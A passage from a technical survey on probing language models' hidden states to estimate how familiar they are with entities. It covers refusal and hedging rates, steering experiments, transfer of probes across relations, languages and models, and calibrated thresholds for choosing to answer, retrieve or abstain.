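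Gemma's refusals also depended heavily on the type of entity. It refused 58% of the time about real athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. His other figures count against the alternative explanation that Gemma knows more about Polish cities. Gemma answered about nearly all of the 60 real cities in the study, but across all four domains it gave mostly correct answers about only 13 of the 149 real entities it answered about. Even if all 13 were cities, it was mostly wrong about roughly three quarters of the cities. The wording of the question may also lower the refusal rate for cities, since "What is" followed by a place name is easy to answer with "a village in Poland".

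Within a single type of entity, Gemma's refusals follow familiarity to some extent. Among the 42 famous athletes, a measure of the concentration of the model's activity separated refused athletes from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955, and a probe reached 0.910. Brzezinka had chosen the layer for a different task, separating famous from invented names, so the result doesn't come from picking the layer that best predicted refusals. Gemma refused on only seven athletes, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval is 0.878.

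Among obscure and invented athletes, the same measure barely predicted which names the model would refuse, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Hidden states near the end of the network, read just before the model starts to answer, predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. One explanation is that these names are all about equally unfamiliar, so something other than familiarity determines which ones the model refuses.

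### Specific answers about unknown names

A model that lacks a fact could also give a vaguer answer that is still true. Srinivas and colleagues call this a Gricean retreat, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs but assert only what they have grounds for. For example, someone who doesn't know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born might still say he is Australian.

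In one experiment, Pythia 1.4B and 12B completed sentences about real and invented subjects. A judge model labeled nearly all of both models' completions as naming something specific, even when the subject was invented. An invented person has no correct birthplace, so a specific answer is normally a fabrication.

Srinivas and colleagues then asked whether the models had simply started down the wrong path. A model writes one token at a time, so once it begins a place name it has to finish it. They therefore gave the models complete answers to compare, such as a wrong town on one side and phrases like "his hometown" or "a region in his country" on the other. For each answer they measured surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the text:

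$$\text{surprisal}(x) = -\ln P(x)$$

An answer with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. The model favours the answer with the lower surprisal. On average, the larger Pythia models favoured the specific answers even for invented subjects, while the smaller ones favoured the general phrases. The paper's summary of its results leaves out the finding about the smaller models.

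More context strengthened the preference for specific answers. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the extra detail distracts the model, because much of the text around an invented name still describes the real person whose name it replaced. That text may also contain clues to a plausible answer.

These results show that recognising an unknown name doesn't automatically make a model more careful, since probes separated real from invented names in the same models. Another probe, trained on the hidden state just before the completion, predicted well whether the completion would be specific. The model therefore has information about both whether a name is real and whether its completion will be specific, but it doesn't use the former to adjust how specific the completion is.

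The surprisal test is weaker evidence about what the models would do in conversation. "Allan Peiper was born in his hometown" is true but hardly anyone would write it, so a model trained to continue ordinary text should give it a low probability even if it hasn't learned where he was born. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that smaller models may favour such phrases only because the words in them are common.

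Gottesman and Geva's comparison includes Pythia 12B, and Srinivas and colleagues tested a version of the same model trained on text with duplicates removed. Pythia 12B hedges on some questions but names specifics when it completes a statement. How often a model hedges therefore depends partly on the format of the prompt, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses about Michael Batkin.

### Changing refusals by steering

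If refusals and familiarity rise and fall together in a model like Gemma, the familiarity signal might cause the refusals, or both might depend on something else. Steering tests this by changing the signal directly. Researchers add a fixed direction $d$ to a hidden state while the model runs, and look at how its answers change:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Ferrando and colleagues found their known-entity and unknown-entity features in base models, which had not been trained as assistants. They added the directions of these features to the chat versions of the models, at the last entity token and the formatting tokens after the question, and searched the answers for common refusal phrases.

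In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100% on 100 test questions about unknown entities, for all four entity types. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly, though it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. Ten random features, added at the same layer and strength, served as a comparison.

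The pushes were large, about twice the length of the hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, using different steering strengths. Without steering, the answer is Berlin. At a strength of 200, the reply is that the model has no access to such information. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, the reply starts to describe him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 it begins with a fragment of a word.

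They also removed the unknown-entity direction instead of adding it. For every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden state, they subtracted the part that writes along $d$, a vector of length 1:

$$W' = W - W d^{\top} d$$

The altered model can no longer write anything in that direction. Its refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the original model's refusals depended on that direction.

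The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals and removing it lowered them, but adding the known-entity direction didn't lower refusals. If recognising a name is enough to make the model answer, that last result needs an explanation. It may be that a single feature captures only part of what the model uses to recognise a name.

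Ferrando and colleagues also asked the models directly, with questions of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes" on average even for unknown entities. The unknown-entity direction made "yes" less likely for known names, and the known-entity direction made it slightly more likely for unknown ones. The internal signal therefore somewhat influences this answer, but the bias towards "yes" makes the question a poor test of familiarity.

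### How refusals change with the strength of the push

Brzezinka ran a more detailed version of this experiment on Gemma-4-12B. He took the average hidden state for famous athletes at layer 30 of 48, subtracted the average for obscure and invented ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave him a familiarity direction. He then added it at every token position in that layer while the model wrote its answer, at 13 different strengths:

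$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}} \cdot d$$

The hidden state has 3,840 numbers, so a strength of 24 is a push of 24/√3840, or about 39% of the hidden state's length, and a strength of 8 is about 13%. These pushes are much smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues used, but they apply to more positions. A negative strength pushes towards "unfamiliar".

| Athletes | No steering | Towards familiar (+8) | Towards unfamiliar (−24) |
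|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% refused | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% refused | 0% | not reported |
| Fabricated | 64% refused | 0% | not reported |

Refusals changed steadily with the strength of the push. When Brzezinka pushed far enough towards "familiar", the model stopped refusing and wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. None of the steered answers triggered his checks for empty, repetitive, non-Polish or garbled text.

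As a comparison, Brzezinka added random directions of the same length. These never produced a refusal, but they garbled between 39% and 100% of the answers, reaching 100% at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because a garbled answer can't be a refusal, so random directions also brought refusals about unknown athletes down to zero. Unlike them, the familiarity direction left the answers readable. Other meaningful directions might do the same, and Brzezinka says that his controls don't show this one to be unique.

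The direction could also reflect more than familiarity. Famous athletes differ from the others in popularity and in whether they are real, and the average difference between the groups includes both. Brzezinka estimated the direction from the same 42 athletes per group that he tested it on, but this probably matters little, because a direction estimated from some of the athletes separated the rest about as well (AUROC 0.800, compared with 0.802).

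He also built a refusal direction at layer 44 from the difference between the model's activations for unfamiliar athletes it refused to describe and for those it described. Steering against this direction cut refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. Steering along it raised refusals by only 5 to 7 percentage points, and had no effect on refusals about famous athletes. So although refusals are easiest to detect at layer 44, they are easier to cause elsewhere.

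### What steering leaves open

These experiments show that a direction related to familiarity can change whether a model refuses. They don't show that the model normally decides that way. Suppose that a later layer measures the hidden state along some direction $u$, also of length 1, and that the model refuses if the result rises by at least 3. Adding $\alpha d$ changes the result by

$$\alpha \, (d \cdot u)$$

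which is only zero if $d$ and $u$ are exactly perpendicular. If $d \cdot u$ is 0.1 and the hidden state has a length of 100, a push of 39% raises the result by 3.9, and the model refuses. But famous and obscure names might normally differ by only 5 units along $d$, which would change the result by 0.5. In that case, the push would control refusals completely, while the natural difference in familiarity would supply a sixth of what the model needs to refuse. The rest would have to come from elsewhere. Real layers aren't this simple, but the same problem arises in any model whose later layers respond to the direction at all.

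Where researchers apply the push also matters. Brzezinka added the direction throughout both the question and the answer, so it could have affected how the model continued a sentence once it had begun to reply. He notes that tracing how the model ordinarily decides would require either pushes only at the end of the prompt, on athletes not used to choose the direction, or a mediation test. For a mediation test, researchers could run the model on an obscure name and replace only the part of the hidden state along $d$ with its value for a famous name, so that the size of the change comes from the model's own behaviour. They could then measure how much of the usual difference in refusals disappears.

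Removing a direction, as Ferrando and colleagues did, comes closer to this because it doesn't need an unnaturally large push. If refusals fall when no part of the model can write to a direction, the model was using something in that direction. But the removal applies at every layer and token, and it also affects any unrelated information that overlaps with the direction. Ferrando and colleagues used the ten random features as a comparison only for adding directions, so it is unclear how many refusals would remain if they removed some other direction.

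### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study behind the earlier examples of Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, proposes a mechanism for how Claude 3.5 Haiku ordinarily decides whether to answer. In this account, the model declines by default when it acts as an assistant, and the signals for a recognised name inhibit that default. The model answers questions about Michael Jordan because his name activates those signals strongly, and declines those about Michael Batkin because his name doesn't.

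The account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also explains why the model wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy, whose name was familiar enough to inhibit the refusal. Anthropic's researchers made the model decline the question by weakening signals that the name had already activated, which is better evidence of how the model ordinarily decides whether to answer than adding an outside direction would be. However, they had to suppress the signals strongly, and a few examples from one model can't show how often its refusals arise this way.

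A default refusal would also explain why familiarity and refusals can be completely unrelated in other models. Recognition can only suppress a refusal that training has created. If Bielik's training never created one, the model would answer questions about known and unknown names alike, however clearly its hidden states separate them. Brzezinka hasn't tested whether pushing Bielik towards "unfamiliar" makes it refuse. If it did, the link between unfamiliarity and refusal would already exist, and the model's natural signal would be too weak to trigger it.

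### When hedging is a useful check

A model like Bielik hedges too rarely for its hedging to confirm or contradict a probe. Only three of 2,520 answers were cautious, so they cover at most three pairs of a model and an athlete, too few to compare with the probe's scores. A confident answer doesn't contradict a low score, because the model answers confidently about nearly everyone. Refusals would be just as uninformative in a model that refused nearly everything.

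Hedging is a better check in a model that answers about some entities and declines others, as Gemma-4-12B does, but only when the entities are of the same type and the question is the same. Suppose a useless probe gives every person a score of 0.3 and every city 0.5. Gemma refuses far more often about people, so the scores would correlate strongly with its refusals even though the probe doesn't distinguish one person from another. Among people alone, there would be no correlation. Similarly, if Gemma refuses to describe a writer who has a high score, the mismatch may come from its caution about biographies and not from a fault in the probe.

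Researchers need to identify hedges by reading the answers, or by using a list of phrases they have checked against answers they read. If the probe learned from labels that count hedges as errors, they should report accuracy separately for the questions the model answered. Otherwise, a good match between the estimate and the model's hedging may only show that the probe has learned to predict hedging.

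Even under these conditions, agreement between low scores and refusals is better evidence that the probe measures familiarity than that it measures accuracy. In the Karpathy example, a probe that detects familiar names would give a high score, which would agree with the model's unhedged answer even though that answer is wrong.

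## Testing the probe on new relations, entity types, languages and models

A probe is most useful for cases that nobody has labelled, and these can differ from the cases it was trained on. A user may name an entity that wasn't in the probe's training data, ask for a different kind of fact or write in another language, and a developer may replace the model. Using a probe on such cases is called transfer. To test one kind of transfer, researchers leave something, such as a language, out of the probe's training data, test the probe on it, and keep everything else as similar as they can.

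| What is new | Held out during training | Tests of entity probes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Every test entity | Accuracy and familiarity |
| Task | A second way of measuring accuracy | Accuracy, from questions to biographies |
| Relation | All questions about certain relations | None known |
| Entity type | Every entity of one type | Familiarity only |
| Language | All prompts in one language | Familiarity only, with the names unchanged |
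| Model | All labels from one model | None known |

The usual design, a random split of entities, tests only the first row.

### New entities and a new task

KEEN's correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 are for entities the probe was not trained on. Those entities were drawn at random from the same dataset as the training entities, so the two groups are similar in type, popularity and the questions asked about them.

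In a harder test, Gottesman and Geva applied probes trained on questions to all 500 people in the biography data. The correlation was 0.60 for Pythia 12B and 0.62 for Vicuna 13B, compared with 0.77 and 0.66 for probes trained on biographies. With 500 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.54 to 0.65, so this estimate is more precise than those for probes trained on biographies.

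The transfer to biographies also weakens the earlier doubt that a KEEN probe might do well just by scoring films above people, since that can't help when every entity is a person. The probe that reads only 50 vocabulary tokens lost more in Pythia, where its correlation fell from 0.59 on questions to 0.40 on biographies. This fits the suspicion that many of those tokens mark the type of entity, although the same probe hardly changed in Vicuna (0.50 and 0.48). Popularity could still explain the transfer, since log page views alone reached a correlation of 0.65 on Vicuna's biography test set.

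### New relations

KEEN's training and test questions cover the same 42 relations, so its results can't show whether a score predicts answers about a kind of fact absent from training, such as a person's employers or awards.

A probe that reads only the name gives the same score whatever the user asks, so a new relation changes the target and leaves the input alone. Success depends on how closely a model's accuracy on one set of relations follows its accuracy on another. If a probe perfectly estimated the true accuracy on relation set A, its expected correlation with the measured accuracy on set B would be

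$$r = \rho_{AB}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_B}$$

where $\rho_{AB}$ is the correlation across entities between the true accuracies on the two sets.

KEEN's data would be enough for a first version of the missing experiment. Researchers would divide the relations into sets A and B, train a separate probe on accuracy over each, and test both probes on new entities using only the questions in set B. The difference between the two probes' correlations with accuracy would show how much predictive performance is lost on unseen relations. Relations that often share an answer, such as director and screenwriter, would have to stay in the same set. Each entity type would also need relations in both sets, because holding out every relation that applies to films would hold out films as well.

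The small number of questions per entity would limit the correlation. Splitting 5.3 questions into two halves leaves about 2.65 in each, which lowers the reliability of the labels to 0.47 under the assumptions used earlier. The correlation could then be at most about 0.69. If $\rho_{AB}$ were 0.6, even a perfect estimate of accuracy on set A would reach a correlation of only 0.41.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment for entity scores. Srinivas and colleagues give separate results for different relations, but they trained and tested each probe within one relation, using five-fold cross-validation (each fifth of the data serves once as the test set). Their Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Probes could tell real names from invented ones even in the smallest model, though not as well as in the larger ones.

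The weakest results were for people and the places where they were born or died. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that label noise is the reason, because the invented names in this group occurred most often in the training text. If, for example, a tenth of the invented names were as familiar to the model as the real ones and a probe separated the rest perfectly, its AUROC would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

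These differences probably come more from the entities than from the relations. In "Allan Peiper was born in", the probe reads the name before the model has reached the relation, "was born in", and the label records only whether the name is real. The group of subjects changes from one result to the next, with people in one and companies in another, for example.

Gekhman and colleagues trained a single probe, which judges a question together with a candidate answer, on 500 questions from each of four relations. Separate probes for each relation led to similar conclusions in early experiments, so pooling the relations seems harmless. However, they tested the pooled probe on the same four relations, not on new ones.

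### Probes that read the whole question

The closest thing to a test on new relations comes from probes that predict whether one answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the hidden state at the last token of a question in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the others, and used the difference as a direction:

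$$w = \mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. They trained the direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on five other datasets. Three cover a single relation each: the country a city is in, a person's year of birth, and the country that won an Olympic event. The other two are simple sums and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text. A separate OpenAI model produced this summary, so it contains no information about the model being tested.

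| Test questions | AUROC, hidden-state direction | AUROC, question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Country of a city | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Year of birth | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Olympic winner | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

The text classifier did better on trivia for five of the six models, but the hidden-state direction carried over better to cities and birth years in all six, and to Olympic winners in five. (The paper describes the direction as ahead on Olympic winners in every model, but its table lists Qwen 2.5 7B at 0.586 for the direction and 0.622 for the text classifier.) The part of the signal that carries over therefore includes more than the question's topic or wording. However, trivia covers so many subjects that some of its questions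 probably ask for countries and birth years too, so these relations weren't strictly new.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained directions on the single-relation datasets and tested them on one another. The directions transferred well between some datasets but not others, and Llama 3.3 70B had the most successful pairs. The directions were mostly at right angles, with a few exceptions such as cities and birth years. The researchers conclude that some directions reflect dataset-specific cues.

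Right angles alone are weak evidence for this, because the correlation between the scores from two directions also depends on how the hidden states vary:

$$\text{corr} = \frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose one direction reads only the first number in a hidden state and another reads only the second. They are at right angles, but if those two numbers correlate at 0.8 across questions, so do the scores. The failed transfers are better evidence, though they can't be blamed on the relation alone, because moving from cities to people changes the type of entity as well.

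A probe can rank new questions well even when its cutoff classifies them poorly. In Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but with a cutoff chosen on trivia it classified only 50% of the city questions correctly. A direction and cutoff trained on cities classified 77% correctly. Similarly, a KEEN probe could plausibly rank entities well on new relations even if a score of 0.6 no longer meant 60% accuracy. Anyone applying a probe to new kinds of question should measure accuracy on a small sample and reset the cutoff.

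#### Mathematics and "I don't know"

The trivia direction did well on sums such as 5 plus 2 but was near chance (50%) on the word problems in GSM8K, of which the models answered 11% to 44% correctly. Directions trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, so the hidden states do contain some information about success on these problems. A single direction therefore doesn't seem to predict success at both recalling facts and working through a problem.

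Some models replied "I don't know" to factual questions although the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. These questions had the lowest scores, below those the models answered wrongly. This supports reading the direction as a measure of confidence, but the labels may explain some of the effect. The researchers counted "I don't know" as wrong when they trained the direction, so these questions helped determine it. Retraining it without them would show how much of the effect remains.

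The extreme cases for Mistral 7B suggest that familiarity contributes to the score. Among its correct answers, the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. As with entity probes, a famous name can get a high score even when the model's answer is wrong.

#### Longer reasoning

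In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming rather than transferring them from trivia. They used a separate probe for each model and setting. For Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, a linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted success on mathematics with an AUROC of 0.84. They didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming.

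They then varied how long GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reasoned before answering. The model gave five answers to each problem, and the most common one counted as its final answer.

| Reasoning | Problems solved | Linear probe AUROC | Non-linear probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The non-linear probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Lugoloobi and colleagues take its better result at high reasoning as a sign that the information is still present in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

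The AUROCs are averages over three datasets, one of which, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30 problems. At high reasoning the model solved 93.3% of these, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranks two failures against 28 successes. With so few failures, an uninformative probe's AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.21, which contributes about 0.07 to the uncertainty of the average. The difference between 0.70 and 0.64 could easily be due to chance.

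A second test used nearly 3,000 competition problems and measured how well a linear probe ranked them by the model's success rate. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.58 at low reasoning to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high, so the decline looks real. The non-linear probe didn't reverse the decline in this test, and reached only 0.11 at high reasoning. The decline may be partly because the labels vary little when the model solves nearly every problem. Another likely reason is that success depends increasingly on steps the model takes after the probe reads its hidden state. On programming problems, the linear probe's AUROC changed little, at 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69 for low, medium and high reasoning.

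The same problems also have difficulty ratings based on how students did. Linear probes predicted these ratings much better than they predicted the models' own success rates, with Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.40 to 0.64. The hidden states therefore contain a strong signal for how hard a problem is for people, and a probe meant to measure what the model can do could rely on that signal instead.

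Nobody has run the equivalent test on entity scores. Collecting new labels while the model reasons would correct the underestimate described earlier, but a probe on the name might predict the new labels less well than the old ones.

### New entity types

In his first Bielik study, Brzezinka trained probes to separate famous from invented names in one domain and tested them on the other three. The mean AUROC across the 12 pairs of training and test domains was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the model. Probes transferred almost perfectly between athletes, writers and musicians, with AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.998. Probes trained on cities had the lowest results, with 0.637 on athletes in the 7B model and 0.652 on musicians in the 11B model.

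The cities had a differently worded question. Using the same wording for writers and cities made transfer to cities almost perfect, as mentioned earlier, but transfer from cities recovered less:

| Bielik model | Numbers in a hidden state | Average over all pairs, original wording | Cities to writers, same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| 4.5B | 2,048 | 0.959 | 0.918 |
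| 7B | 4,096 | 0.919 | 0.825 |
| 11B | 4,096 | 0.931 | 0.816 |

Brzezinka suggests that the hidden states of places vary less, so a probe fitted to them is too specific to work well elsewhere. Another possible reason is that each probe was trained on only 84 names, and famous cities are so easy to separate from invented ones that many different sets of weights would do it perfectly. Longer hidden states allow more such sets, most of which would have nothing to do with familiarity in general. This fits the results in the table, where transfer from cities gets worse as the hidden state gets longer and is almost the same in the two models with hidden states of equal length. Four models are too few to be sure, but training on several types of entity would guard against both problems.

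All these tests use invented names as the unfamiliar group. Brzezinka made these names in a similar way in every domain, so a probe may transfer partly because it detects features that invented names share. Testing transfer on famous and obscure real names would remove that possibility.

The results also concern familiarity, so they don't show that a knowledge score would carry over to new entity types. KEEN's training data mix all types of entity. A version trained without films might rank films correctly but underestimate the language model's accuracy on them, because questions about films are easier. Researchers could test this by leaving one type out of the training data at a time and checking the squared error as well as the correlation.

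### New languages

In his second study, Brzezinka asked about the same entities in Polish and English, leaving their names unchanged. He trained a probe in one language and tested it in the other on six models, four from the Bielik family and two from Google's Gemma-4 family. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their within-language AUROC when separating famous names from invented ones, and 92% to 100% when separating famous names from obscure real ones.

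In this design, the probe had already trained on every test name in the other language. It had thousands of weights and fewer than a hundred names to learn, so it could partly memorise which names were famous. Brzezinka therefore repeated the test with different entities in training and testing. The Bielik models still kept 98% to 100%, but the Gemma models kept only 74% to 93%.

Reporting such losses as a percentage of AUROC makes them look small, because a useless probe still scores 0.5. Suppose a Gemma probe has an AUROC of 0.95 within one language. If it keeps 74% of that, its AUROC falls to 0.70, less than half of its original advantage over chance. If it keeps 93%, its AUROC falls to 0.88 and it retains about 85% of the advantage.

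Gemma's probes did slightly worse on average in English than in Polish, by 0.001 to 0.034, so difficulty with Polish questions doesn't explain its weaker signal. Brzezinka concludes that Gemma is less familiar with these Polish entities. That explains a weaker signal in both languages, but it doesn't fully explain the loss when a probe trained in one language is tested in the other. With a weaker signal, the probe may rely more on details that differ between Polish and English prompts.

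The experiment changes only the words around the name, using one template for each language. In practice, switching languages often changes the name too, from "Warszawa" to "Warsaw" or into another alphabet. The model would then process different tokens and might link them to different parts of its training text. The experiment doesn't test this case, which would directly change the input to a probe that reads the last entity token.

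### New models

The basic method has worked in every model family researchers have tried, but they have trained a new probe for each model. As Brzezinka points out, similar results in two models don't establish that the models represent familiarity in the same way.

A probe's weights don't carry over because the order of the numbers in a hidden state is arbitrary. The first section used a toy hidden state of (1.0, −0.5) and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which give an output of 0.4. Imagine a second model that is identical except that it stores the two numbers in the opposite order, with all its later weights adjusted to match. It would produce exactly the same text, but the same probe would compute 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.1. More generally, if the second model's hidden state is $h' = Rh$ for some invertible matrix $R$, the probe needs the weights

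$$\theta' = (R^{-1})^{\top}\theta$$

to give the same score. Two models trained separately aren't exact copies of each other, so no $R$ will match them perfectly, and their hidden states may not even have the same length.

A model that has been trained further is a special case because it starts with the same internal representations as the original. After light fine-tuning of LLaMA 2 7B, the KEEN probe's predictions still reflected new knowledge, but not the fall in accuracy on other entities. Brzezinka's models include PLLuM 8B and the Llama 3.1 8B model it was built from. This pair would make a good test after much heavier training, but he fitted a separate probe to each model instead of testing one probe on both.

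#### Aligning two models

It may be possible to align two models' hidden states without labelling answers from both. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this with *FacLens*, a small neural network that predicts whether a model will answer a single question wrongly. It reads the hidden state from a middle layer at the end of the question. They used two Llama models, a Mistral model and Qwen2 1.5B.

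They first trained one network on hidden states from all four models together, adding a linear layer for Qwen2 because its hidden states have a different length. This network did about as well on each model as one trained on that model alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relation between hidden states and wrong answers is similar across models. In their notation, the probability of a wrong answer given a hidden state $X$ in the combined data is

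$$P_{\text{mix}}(y \mid X) = \sum_i \beta_i(X)\, P_i(y \mid X)$$

where $P_i$ is the probability for model $i$ and $\beta_i(X)$ is the chance that $X$ came from that model.

The conclusion holds only if the models' hidden states overlap. If each model's hidden states occupy a separate region, $\beta_i(X)$ is 1 for the model that produced $X$ and 0 for the rest. The combined probability then equals that model's own probability, however much the models differ, and a flexible network can learn a separate rule for each region. Hidden states from separately trained models are probably easy to tell apart, so the good combined result is weak evidence of a shared pattern.

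More usefully, Wang and colleagues transferred the network to a model without labels. This method, called unsupervised domain adaptation, needs answers from only the first model. The second model processes the questions without answering them, and training aligns its hidden states with the first model's, using batches matched by question. They report that this works well enough to avoid labelling each new model.

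This training doesn't use the new model's own answers, so the network could learn mainly which questions are hard for most models. Ashuach and colleagues' method would separate this general difficulty from what the new model itself knows, because it tests only on questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. The same test could be applied to entities by using names that one model knows and the other doesn't, but nobody appears to have tried it.

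#### What a new model requires

Probes on single questions don't need many examples for retraining. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results on trivia with 160 examples, and with 2,560 they matched the results from their full training set of 48,540. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did almost as well with 1,000 questions as with 2,000. Retraining an entity probe takes more work, because each label requires several answers.

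Researchers may also be able to predict how good a new probe will be. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, with up to a million labels. One task was to tell true from false statements covering 37 Wikidata relations. With the most labels, the error (1 minus AUROC) followed a simple rule:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. For Qwen2.5, $A$ was 0.15 and $\alpha$ was 0.22, so going from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers the predicted error from about 0.10 to 0.06. The constants differ between model families. Wu and Wei also modelled the effect of the number of labels. Rules fitted on a family's smaller models predicted the error for its next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. These probes score complete statements, so the constants wouldn't apply to entity scores, but the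 same approach might work for them.

Tests of entity scores cover a much narrower range of models than tests of other probes:

| What the probe predicts | Size of models tested |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over many questions about an entity | 1.5 to 13 billion parameters |
| Familiarity of a name | 70 million to 14 billion |
| A single fact or answer | 70 million to 70 billion |
| Truth of a complete statement | 500 million to 72 billion |

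The first row covers only KEEN's six models, all of them transformers from 2023 or earlier. None was trained to reason at length before answering. Gottesman and Geva didn't test KEEN on recurrent models, but they expect it to work on them because other researchers found that one such model, Mamba, also recalls facts through the last token of the subject's name.

Filling these gaps requires access to a model's hidden states, which in practice means having its weights or working for its developer. An ordinary online service returns only text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. Developers can examine their own closed models, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders can't train a probe on such a model or check a developer's results. Nor can they use a probe trained on an open model, even with a perfect method for aligning the two models' hidden states, because the probe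 would still need the closed model's hidden states as input.

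## Using the estimate to answer, retrieve or abstain

A system can use an estimate of how likely the model is to be right to decide whether to let it answer from memory, search for documents and add them to the question (retrieval), or decline to answer (abstention). Nobody seems to have published a complete system built on KEEN scores, but separate studies cover most of the steps.

### Finding the entity

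Before a probe can score an entity's name, a system must find that name in the question. *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) used the entity linker BLINK, which matches names in a text to database entries, for a method that searches only when an entity is unpopular. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model for a similar job on 40,000 examples written by a larger one. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and spurious entities, was 89.9%. Errors at this step affect the estimate because the probe will score whatever text it receives.

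Ambiguous names are harder because a probe that reads only the name gives every entity called "The Deep" the same score, even if a linker has identified it as a film from the rest of the question. One remedy is to put a short description before the name, as in "This document describes the film The Deep". The last entity token can then reflect both the description and the name, though the probe would need retraining on prompts of this form. If the linker can't resolve the name, the system should ask the user which entity they mean.

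Some questions name several entities. Min and colleagues average how often the names occur in a training text and search if the average is below 1,000. If one name occurs a million times and another 50 times, the average is about 500,000, so this rule would not trigger a search even though the second name is rare. When the answer depends on every entity, the lowest knowledge score is a safer guide than the average.

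### Recalibrating the score on real errors

A score is calibrated if, among all the cases that get 0.7, about 70% turn out right. Raw scores often fail this test, especially when the probe learned a different target, such as whether a name is real. The usual repair is Platt scaling, which passes the score $s$ through an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

Developers fit $a$ and $b$ on questions about entities the probe hasn't trained on, using the model's actual right and wrong answers.

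A knowledge score is the same for every question about an entity, so it makes sense to fit a separate $b$ for each kind of question. Suppose $a$ is 4, and $b$ is −1 for questions about a person's country and −3 for questions about their employer. For a person with a score of 0.6, the chance of a right answer is 0.80 for the country and 0.35 for the employer.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the probabilities are from the results. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins and averages the gaps:

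$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. When Brzezinka used his familiarity probe to predict errors in four models, its ECE was between 0.41 and 0.64. Platt scaling lowered it to between 0.00 and 0.06.

The low ECE does not show that the scores can help choose which questions to answer. Qwen3 14B was wrong about 98% of the entities, so predicting a 98% chance of error for every entity would also give an ECE of zero, without distinguishing between them. Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match observed error rates, so a separate measure is needed to show whether the scores rank entities well.

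### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what errors and searches cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a search costs 0.2, and the model is still wrong 5% of the time after searching. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer from memory, the expected costs are

$$\text{memory} = 1 - p, \qquad \text{search} = 0.2 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.25$$

The model should therefore answer from memory only when $p$ is above 0.75.

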